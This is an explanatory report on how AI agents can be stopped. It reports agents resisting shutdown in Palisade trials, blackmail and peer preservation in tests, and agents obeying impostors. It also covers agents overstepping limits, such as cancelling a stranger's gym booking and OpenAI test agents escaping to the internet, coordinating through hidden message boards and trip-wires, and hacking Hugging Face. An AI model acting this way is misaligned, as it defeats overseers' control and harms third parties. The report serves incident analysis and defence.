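Six of the seven models stopped less often without the signature. DeepSeek stopped more often without it, possibly because the signed version's more complicated set of replies gave it more ways to answer unclearly. In the unsigned runs, models failed to stop most often after the budget warning. Fable 5 failed to stop on 70% of those warnings on Terminal-Bench but only 2% on SWE-bench.

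In the last column, an agent fails if it stops, because an agent that obeys any stop request it reads can be halted by anyone able to put text in front of it, including a competitor or a vandal. Broadly, the models that stopped most readily for their operators were also the easiest to halt with a hidden request. Qwen ignored all the hidden requests but also many real ones. DeepSeek came closest to avoiding both errors. Each model received only 32 hidden requests, all using the wording about a human overseer, so small differences in that column mean little.

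A signature ought to help agents obey genuine shutdown orders and reject forged ones, but the main experiment tested only whether they obeyed genuine ones. An agent could therefore get a perfect score without checking any signatures. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped for nearly all the orders on Terminal-Bench but checked only 7% of them. It is unknown how often it would stop for a forged order when it had the means to detect the forgery.

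Agents outside such replays have made the same mistake. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents with email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher adopted the display name of the person who owned an agent called Ash. In the channel where Ash had already turned this researcher away, it detected that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused again. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the impostor as its owner.

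Ash then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the impostor reassigned administrative access to Ash. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that Ash also obeyed an order to shut the system down, but the conversation they reproduce shows Ash only beginning to prepare the shutdown. They suggest writing the owner's permanent user number into the agent's instructions. That would work on Discord but is harder for an agent that takes orders through several services, some of which may have no equivalent to that number.

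A false stop order can also spread. Another researcher persuaded Ash to treat a shared document as its rules and later edited the document. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down.

### Experiments with much higher rates

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a task, set up a shutdown mechanism that would stop it before it finished, and counted how often it interfered with the mechanism. According to Perez, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

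Most of the models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This was unexpected, because the system prompt is standing text that ranks above whatever a user types, and developers normally put instructions there to give them more weight. Perez concludes that even a firm instruction is only one of the things a model weighs.

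Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had already offered a more ordinary explanation for Palisade's early results. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (July 2025), they examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model treated as its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

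Palisade's larger set of trials, published that September as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al.), shows that telling a model to allow shutdown is not always enough. The result does not refute Rajamanoharan and Nanda, because "allow yourself to be shut down" does not specify which order takes priority when shutdown and the task conflict, as "shutdown comes before the task" does. Both teams describe an agent trying to finish its job, and neither explanation requires a general wish to survive.

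Whether ambiguity is the whole explanation is still disputed. Training might instead give models a strong tendency to finish tasks, which a sufficiently clear instruction can override. A clearer prompt would remove the behaviour in either case, so that result alone cannot show which explanation is right. If ambiguity is the whole cause, a developer can fix the problem by correcting the prompt, but a learned tendency to finish could reappear in any situation the prompt doesn't cover. Kimi postponed a shutdown it had just verified, but this is only weak evidence for such a tendency because its instructions allowed it to postpone.

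Models have also often resisted shutdown in scenarios designed to pressure them. In an Anthropic experiment that Perez recounts, researchers placed leading 2025 models in a simulated company and threatened them with decommissioning. The models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Because the scenario gave them both a threat and a way to counter it, the result shows what such models can do under those conditions, not how often an office assistant would resort to blackmail.

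Removing the pressure lowers the rate but does not bring it close to zero. *The Shadow Self* (2026), by Chen Chen and colleagues, covers 21 agents in realistic scenarios with no malicious instructions or attackers. Perez cites a rate of 15.8% for resisting shutdown in these scenarios, which is among the lowest for any motive and below the 26.0% for avoiding effort. The 15.8% is still more than four times the highest average in *ShutdownMod*, but the two figures measure different things. Chen and colleagues grouped misbehaviour in invented scenarios by motive, while Biyani and colleagues counted replies to an explicit order.

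A model may also act to protect a different model from shutdown. In March 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues published a study of this behaviour, which they call peer preservation. It became more frequent when models knew of other models in the scenario, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that models may be imitating people protecting one another, which is common in their training data. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations are tentative, and the behaviour was observed in experimental scenarios. If it also occurs in ordinary use, a company that assigns one model to switch off another will need another way to shut it down that does not depend on a model.

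### From the test to ordinary use

A model that recognises a test may behave better, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and play along. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher on average. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 once the judges could see the request and the reply.

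The request therefore makes a real conversation look much more like a test. However, these judges readily suspect tests. Transcripts of genuine use in a separate collection scored 0.81 on average, so the interrupted SWE-chat sessions looked about as natural to the judges as real ones. That makes SWE-chat the most informative of the three sets, and four of the seven models had no recorded non-compliance on it. The scores come from outside judges, so they do not show what the tested models inferred or whether it changed their replies.

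None of these percentages predicts how often agents will ignore stop orders in ordinary use. That would require knowing how many stop orders people give to working agents and how many the agents ignore, and Perez notes that no such base rates exist. All of Biyani and colleagues' tasks involved software, and the agents' goals came from the prompt. An agent that had picked up an unwanted goal in training might be more resistant to being stopped.

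These 63,000 tests also began only when the order to stop arrived. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored as perfectly compliant. The same gap weakens the theoretical proposals to rank obedience above every task.

Thorstad argues that it would take substantially more and stronger evidence to show that it is difficult to design agents that accept shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The newer results do not provide that evidence, but they do support the more modest conclusion that an operator should expect an occasional agent to keep working after a clear order to stop, and should have another way to stop it.

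### When a refusal has any force

A model's reply, including a refusal, has no effect until the harness acts on it. In *ShutdownMod* the software blocked every task command, so no refusal kept work going. In Palisade's trials the model's commands took effect and the shutdown mechanism was part of the environment it could act on, so a reply that would be harmless in *ShutdownMod* could disable the off-switch.

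Whether an agent stops also depends on its harness. When one of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* pressed the agent Ash to make amends for a breach of privacy, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it replied again whenever someone new addressed it, because the harness kept delivering messages and Ash had no command for blocking them. In *ShutdownMod*, a model that chose to stop only returned the right word, and another program would still have had to end the process. *Agents of Chaos* also found agents reporting that they had finished a job when the state of the system showed otherwise, so an agent's statement that it has stopped needs checking.

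A stop order can go to the model or to the harness. The model receives a typed order as more text alongside its current task, and may misread it, treat it as suspect or put the task first. Sending the order to the harness avoids these problems. Perez argues that the authority to stop an agent must rest on controls that the agent "cannot alter, disable, or circumvent". Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result suggests that clear instructions still help, but every set of tests so far has included at least one model that did not follow them reliably.

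The program that verifies an order's signature is ordinary software, so it could also operate the outside switch, halting the harness once it confirms that the order is genuine. The main reason to ask the model first is to let it save its work or undo an unfinished change. A cautious operator could give it a short, fixed time to do so and then halt the harness regardless of the model's reply.

An external off switch works only as long as the agent cannot control it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could run any command on their machines, some of them with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Shapira and colleagues limited the risk by giving each agent an isolated virtual machine in the cloud. On a personal computer, the same software would have had access by default to all the owner's files, credentials and services.

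## Can people stop an agent that runs on their own computer?

People can almost always stop a program on a computer within reach, but any work an agent has started through its owner's online accounts continues when the computer is off. The best-documented personal agents run on OpenClaw, a free harness released in November 2025. The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* also ran on it, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats*. Owners give it orders through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that OpenClaw has wide access to a personal computer because it inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it by default.

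### Local agents and hybrids

People use "local agent" for two arrangements. In a fully local agent, the model and the harness both run on the owner's machine, so the agent can work without an internet connection and no vendor can withdraw it. In a hybrid, the harness runs on the owner's machine but sends requests to a vendor's model. OpenClaw agents are typically hybrids that use models such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT.

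Either the owner or the vendor can stop a hybrid agent. The owner can stop the harness, and the vendor can stop serving the model, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite that withdrawal as a sign of how abruptly a state can change access to a model.

The owner can also cut off the agent's access to the vendor's model by deleting the key that the harness uses to identify itself to the vendor. The key comes from the owner's account, and the owner can delete it on the vendor's website from any phone. This helps when the owner is away from home, provided the harness has no other model to fall back on. A fully local agent doesn't use a vendor's model, so it has no such key to delete.

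Disconnecting the computer from the internet cuts a hybrid agent off from its model, but a fully local agent can still edit or delete files on the disk. Neither can send an email or make a payment until the connection returns.

### What a home computer can run

Memory is the main limit on a fully local agent. A model's size is its number of parameters, the learned numbers in its weights. People who run models at home often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which loses some accuracy. A model with 35 billion parameters then takes up 17.5 GB, and one with a trillion takes up 500 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 GB of memory, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by Ahmad Osman.

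| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | 32 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 1 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1,000 billion | 500 GB | 16 |

Muse Glimmer is the open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed its permissive licence. The table counts only the memory that the weights need. A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and an agent's text grows with every step of a long job.

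Speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its memory, as the AI researcher Colin Raffel explains in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*. The "A3B" in the model's name means it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads 1.5 GB per token instead of 17.5 GB, although all the parameters must still be in memory. A computer that reads 150 GB per second could therefore produce at most 100 tokens a second, compared with fewer than 9 if it had to read every parameter for each token. Raffel reports that the model runs at useful speeds on an M5 MacBook Pro and that one index places it close to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model from September 2025.

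The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that models small enough to run on one RTX 5090 graphics card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and it cautions that the real gap may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. It also estimates that open-weight models of any size, including many too large for a single card, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Osman predicts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, one of the large open-weight models of 2026, in late 2027. He expects this to be a new, more efficient model, since the full weights of GLM-5.2 do not fit on the card.

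A home computer at the end of 2026 can therefore run a capable agent, though it is weaker than the ones vendors sell. A commenter on the forum post *How far behind are open models* sometimes chooses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model over a commercial one because it "forces tight supervision", which helps them keep understanding the code.

Small models may also be worse at obeying an instruction to stop. Qwen 3.8 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B, which both fit on one graphics card, were among the least compliant models in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. Two models from the same developer are too few to establish a pattern, but their owners would be wise to stop the program themselves rather than rely on the model to obey.

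### Shutting down one agent

Suppose a hybrid OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's home computer. It answers her email, rents servers through her cloud account and pays bills through a payment service. She notices payments she never approved and decides to stop everything.

She starts with the gateway, the background program OpenClaw depends on to receive messages and run scheduled jobs. She can stop it by typing a command on the computer itself, which is faster than asking for a stop in chat. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, the chat reply "Scheduled Gateway stop" confirms only that the stop is scheduled. The gateway then allows current work a grace period before it cancels whatever remains, and another payment could go through in that time. The typed command counts as successful even if it finds no installed service to stop, so she should check afterwards that nothing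 is still running.

Owners commonly install the gateway as a service, which the operating system starts automatically and restarts after a crash. If an owner kills the process by force, the system may treat this as a crash and start it again. OpenClaw's own stop command prevents that, but on Linux the stop lasts only until the next login or boot. To keep the service off for longer, she can "mask" it, which makes the system refuse even a deliberate start until she removes the mask. On a Mac, the stop lasts through a reboot only if she adds the `--disable` option.

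Stopping the gateway may not cancel scheduled tasks. According to *OpenClaw gateway explained*, an unofficial guide from The OpenClaw Playbook, OpenClaw's own scheduled jobs don't run while the gateway is down but can run once it is back. The user should delete any unwanted jobs before restarting it. An agent that can run commands may also have added a job to the computer's own scheduler, which works without the gateway. For example, a short script there could use a saved key to pay a bill every Friday without the harness or the model.

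None of this affects jobs the agent has started elsewhere. A server it rented will keep running and costing her money until she logs in to the cloud provider and deletes it. The server might even be running a second copy of the harness. She also needs to look for keys or users the agent created in her cloud account, forwarding rules in her email, and recurring payments.

She then has to cancel the live credentials. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, written for suspected break-ins, recommends stopping the process, closing the gateway to outside connections and restricting who can message the agent, and only then replacing passwords and keys. If money is leaving the account, she would do better to freeze the payment service first, which she can do from her phone. Changing the email password may not be enough, because some services issue tokens that keep working after a password change.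 She also has to revoke the agent's access in the account settings.

Replacing credentials matters most if an attacker caused the problem, because a stolen key also works from the attacker's computer. According to IMDA, a public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical. By mid-February, researchers had also found 824 malicious "skills" (add-ons that extend what an agent can do) in OpenClaw's public marketplace. Some carried malware that steals data from Apple users.

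None of these steps can recall messages the agent has already sent. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), software engineer Chris Boyd gave his OpenClaw agent access to iMessage, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. The owner in the example can ask the payment service to reverse the payments and can write to anyone who received a wrong email, but she depends on their cooperation.

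Before she uses the agent again, she needs to know why it misbehaved. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, and if the agent saves them in its long-term memory, they survive a restart. IMDA therefore recommends restoring the whole environment from a clean copy. By default, OpenClaw's logs go to a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts, so she should copy them before restarting. The agent's session transcripts are in a separate folder under her user account.

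### Pulling the plug

Cutting the power stops the gateway, any model on the machine and every local script at once, whatever the agent is trying to do. A laptop has a battery, so its owner has to hold down the power button. Cutting the power is probably the best first step when a fully local agent is deleting files.

Turning off the computer doesn't stop the rented server, revoke the live credentials or cancel a payment request that has already reached the payment service. The shutdown may also be temporary, because a gateway installed as a service can start again when the power returns. The owner should keep the machine offline when she turns it back on, and disable the service before reconnecting.

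For the hybrid in the example, disconnecting the internet is usually better than cutting the power. It cuts the harness off from the vendor's model, the email account and the payment service at once, and leaves the logs in place. She can then stop the process normally.

### When the owner finds out too late

Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent kept deleting her email, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She had told it to seek approval before acting. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), it lost that instruction during context compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. In posts reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that orders from her phone failed to stop the agent, so she ran to the machine and killed the processes. That worked only because she was close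 enough to get there. An owner who was travelling would have had to revoke the agent's access through the email provider.

Even an instant off-switch would have been useless in an Australian case that came to light in August 2026. A man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was using OpenClaw to book gym classes. The underlying model was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to Willison. The agent first found a way to book classes well beyond the gym's normal limit. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list when he asked whether it could move him to the top. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* reports that the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by trying to cancel the reservation of the person in first place. The cancellation went through, and Andrew moved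 up to third. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

Andrew had not told the agent to interfere with anyone else's booking, and he learned from its report that it had cancelled one. By then the cancellation was complete, so stopping the agent would not have helped. The agent could not reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026). The person who lost the place had no control over the agent. Only the gym could have protected them, by checking who was allowed to cancel.

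A requirement for approval before each cancellation would have helped, but Yue's case shows that an agent can easily lose such a requirement when it exists only as text. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through software outside the model wherever possible, because a written instruction can be bypassed or "forgotten". If the payment service itself requires the owner to confirm each transfer, that check still applies when the agent has lost the instruction.

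### What the owner gains and gives up

The owner of a fully local agent can physically access every part of it, work offline and keep using a model after its vendor withdraws it. Raffel adds that vendors often retire versions people rely on and hide much of how their models work. The owner of a hybrid gets only physical access to the harness, and the agent may send the files and emails it reads to the vendor as part of its requests.

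The drawback of full custody is that nobody else watches for misuse. A vendor can screen requests with safety classifiers and close an account. Open-weight models run at home lack these classifiers, and Raffel notes that users can also remove a model's safety training by training it further. He still opposes keeping models closed, and wants more research into making open ones harder to misuse.

Losing the vendor's oversight may matter less than it seems to a careful owner, since the gym incident happened with a vendor's model. It matters more to the potential victims of someone who uses an agent to commit fraud, because no vendor can cut the agent off, and seizing that person's computer doesn't remove other people's copies of the model.

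Broad permissions make an agent harder for its owner to stop. An agent running under its owner's account may be able to change the startup settings, delete the logs or reinstall a service the owner has removed. IMDA recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, with the kill switch out of the agent's reach. At home, the simplest outside control is a router whose password the agent doesn't have. A separate computer protects the files on the main one but not any account the owner connects to the agent, such as the inbox that Yue's agent could access from a Mac mini.

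Security agencies mostly advise individuals to limit that access in advance. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority urged people to keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data and encouraged parents to check whether their children were using such tools, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Warns OpenClaw AI Agents Pose Major Cybersecurity*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security went further and advised that only IT experts use OpenClaw, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*. After the gym incident, ASD advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions.

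In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) recommends that individuals use an account without administrator rights, install add-ons only from trusted sources, require human approval for irreversible actions and replace keys regularly. Neither this list nor ASD's notice includes steps for shutting an agent down. CSA's separate list for organisations recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a clean copy. The list for individuals omits this step, although a home user with a compromised agent needs to do the same.

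Limiting an agent's access makes sense because it leaves the owner fewer accounts to check during a shutdown. For the accounts an agent does need, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggested to IT Brew using credentials that expire after a set time. The agent then loses access unless someone renews them, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Cloud services already offer such credentials, but a home user's email or payment provider may not.

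## Can companies stop the agents they host in the cloud?

A company that hosts its agents in the cloud has more ways to stop them than a home user does, and it has staff to do it. But it may run tens of thousands of agents at once, far more than its staff can watch. In July 2026, OpenAI controlled the models, the harness and the machines its agents started from, yet it took nine days to learn that some of those agents had broken into another company.

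### Where a company can intervene

In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji sort off-switches by level, from the hardware an AI system runs on to the software through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", meaning whoever has the technical control to stop the system at that level. The intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the legal owner of the technology. The table applies this idea to a company that rents its machines from a cloud provider.

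| Level | Who can act | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Side effect of the broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint (the address where the model takes requests) | The vendor, or the company if it runs the model itself | Close one account or key | Stop serving the model | Everything built on the model stops |
| Harness | The company | End one agent's session | End all sessions and block new ones | Jobs stop half-finished |
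| Credentials | The company's administrators and outside services | Revoke one token | Disable every account the agents use | People and programs sharing those accounts lose access |
| Network | The company, its cloud provider or an internet provider | Block one address | Cut all outbound traffic | Ordinary software loses its connections |
| Machines | The company or its cloud provider | Shut down one virtual machine | Shut down the whole cluster | Unrelated jobs stop, and evidence held in memory disappears |
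| Power | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the data centre | Other customers' services fail |

Narrow stops cause less disruption but require more information. To revoke one token, a company has to know which agent is misbehaving and which token it is using, whereas it can cut all outbound traffic without knowing either. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions a shutdown order raises: where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. A company that doesn't know where the incident originates has to guess or use a broader stop.

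The measures needed also depend on the type of incident. If an outsider is misusing a commercial model, the vendor can block that person's internet address or restrict their access. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect the response to require a combination of broader measures and more coordination between the people who control those measures.

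Switching off a machine can also fail to stop an agent, because cloud software commonly restarts a failed job on another machine. The operator has to cancel the job as well.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant the agents to have no contact with one another or with the open internet. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. These are the main events in the two accounts, with times in UTC:

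| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in a shared software repository | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the repository | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
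| 4–6 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, revoked credentials and rebuilt the repository |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
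| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert at 12:03 led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR gives the review period's formal starting date as 26 June but says nearly all its evidence dates from 7 July or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the evidence for what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI.

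### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. When OpenAI investigated the repository's failure on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance.

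The decision of 27 June was a failure to act on something people had already detected. The failure is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test, during which an alert about hacking can seem normal. But nobody had authorised them to attack the repository, and a rule separating permitted targets from forbidden ones would have made the alert harder to dismiss.

OpenAI first stopped the agents on 5 July, but the stop was too narrow. It took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to gain administrator rights. The rebuilt repository had been online for less than two days when an agent reached the internet again. Later on 8 July, agents set up a new message board. OpenAI notes that their model had trained while the earlier board existed. Rebuilding the repository erased the old messages but not anything the model may have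 learned from using them.

### Who stopped the attack

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion from a combination of security signals, which its monitoring system sorts using a language model. Detection was difficult because, in the company's words, the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

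Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It could do all of this on its own systems, but it still did not know which model was behind the attack. It considered both a vendor's model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model.

The attack may already have been fading when Hugging Face cut off access. Many agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running at about the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why.

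Local custody helped the victim, Hugging Face, analyse the attack. The company first tried commercial models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. Its staff used the model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

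### How OpenAI found out

Cutting the agents off from Hugging Face did not stop agents from attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. Stopping the earlier agents would therefore not have been enough to prevent this.

Responders first tried to stop the tests five and a half hours after that day's alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying machine. One agent completed its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

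The activity that set off this alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the connection during cleanup, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies could match their evidence only once they were in contact, four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure and a week after it had cut off the agents.

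The harm had taken much less time. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials appeared on the agents' message board 29 minutes after the upload that opened the breach. Even a prompt response to the upload could easily have come too late. OpenAI had better opportunities to intervene when it received warnings in May, June and early July.

### Shutting down the models

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it acted at almost every level except cutting the power. It blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages. It initially blocked all outbound network access for research jobs, wiped the compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster.

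Finding every running copy of the research models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since identified. OpenAI had custody of the weights and a strong reason to look, yet it took nine days from 20 July to find and shut down that version. An ordinary company may have similar trouble if its departments start agents without keeping a shared list.

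A vendor imposed these shutdowns on itself, and they had little direct effect on customers. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but OpenAI reports no effect on the availability of its products. It argues that customers' versions have safeguards the test agents lacked. In a later test, the production version of ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That supports treating the product differently from the test, though the figure is OpenAI's own. The episode provides little evidence of how readily a vendor would withdraw a model that earns most of its revenue.

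The restart on 7 July shows why a pause needs conditions for ending it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about but had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for others. After the attack, it approved restarts job by job, with a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and review. It kept ExploitGym disabled internally and did not let even lower-risk cyber tests resume automatically. It also moved the research models' weights into restricted storage and told METR that its own researchers could not use the main model. Anthropic attached a specific condition to ending a different kind of stop, the government-ordered withdrawal of June 2026. Perez recounts that it restored worldwide access to Fable 5 after training a filter against the bypass that had prompted the order.

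OpenAI has also changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. It now monitors agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff who receive an emergency alert cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under the new rule, the uncertainty about the significance of the 27 June test, which was allowed to continue, would be a reason to stop it.

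OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and METR's review did not cover it. An alert in June had already reached people who let the test continue. OpenAI is therefore working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and on a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

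### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Few incidents have such a detailed record. Perez examined some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, many of which did not involve agents, and kept 1,213 for analysis. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded these using rules he had fixed in advance. About 970 of them, or roughly 80%, involved no stop.

Perez examined what was missing in incidents where a stop had been possible. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a stop. For physical harms and incidents involving agents, it was mostly technical capacity. Companies that host agents in the cloud should therefore pay particular attention to whether their controls work. OpenAI, however, had the authority and many means to end its own tests, but did not understand in time what its agents were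 doing. That fits Perez's division only if detection counts as part of technical capacity.

The 80% figure comes from a collection of harms, so it does not measure how often off-switches fail. If an operator stops an agent before it hurts anyone, the event may never enter the collection. Some harms, such as a single damaging false answer, are complete before anyone could intervene. Both effects make successful stops look rarer in the data than they are among all attempts to stop an agent.

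Using language models to classify the incidents adds uncertainty. Using two models from different laboratories guards against the quirks of one, but both can make the same mistake, such as treating a report that does not mention a shutdown as proof that none happened. In METR's own investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and in another run it invented differences between two datasets. Sorting incidents into categories may be easier than working with METR's extremely long transcripts, but the 80% is still better treated as a rough estimate.

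### Preparing for a stop

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on AI agents in August 2026. According to Gulf News, the centre warns that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models. The centre recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires, using several layers of protection, and watching for attempts to gain more access.

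This advice fits the July incident well. Once a company cuts the link to the model, all the agents that use it stop getting new instructions, even if the company cannot tell which ones are misbehaving. Network limits can then contain any scripts the agents have left running. Even then, other services may still be processing earlier requests. Gulf News therefore urges companies to decide before an incident who may stop an agent and who may approve a restart. It recommends involving business staff as well as technicians, who may know how to disconnect a payments agent but not which payments cannot wait.

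A company can test these arrangements with the stand-down drill described earlier. Homeland Security Newswire argues that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until the agents have passed. The drill checks more than whether a single model obeys a typed order, since a group of agents can continue work that one member has stopped.

The July agents did this in several ways. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which later directed hundreds of others. Some agents set up automatic "trip-wires" that sent information to the board after the agents themselves had stopped running. A drill that ends when the last agent stops would miss both the handover and the trip-wires. A better drill would keep monitoring accounts and network traffic for some time afterwards, then start a fresh agent in the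 same environment to see whether it resumes the old work.

Most drills also fail to test detection, the hardest part, because the staff know when the exercise begins and which agents to stop. Testing it requires an unannounced drill, in which an agent does something forbidden but harmless and the company measures how long its staff take to notice, identify the agent and end its work. If OpenAI had run one before June, it might have learned that its on-call staff would recognise a warning and let the test continue.

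Commercial kill switches can shorten the last of those steps. CrowdStrike's, released in November 2026, is part of a wider product that monitors an organisation's agents, according to Cybernews. But the July incident supports the objection from Ariel Parnes of Mitiga that detection is the harder part. OpenAI could stop its tests on the day it decided to, but it decided weeks after the first warnings.

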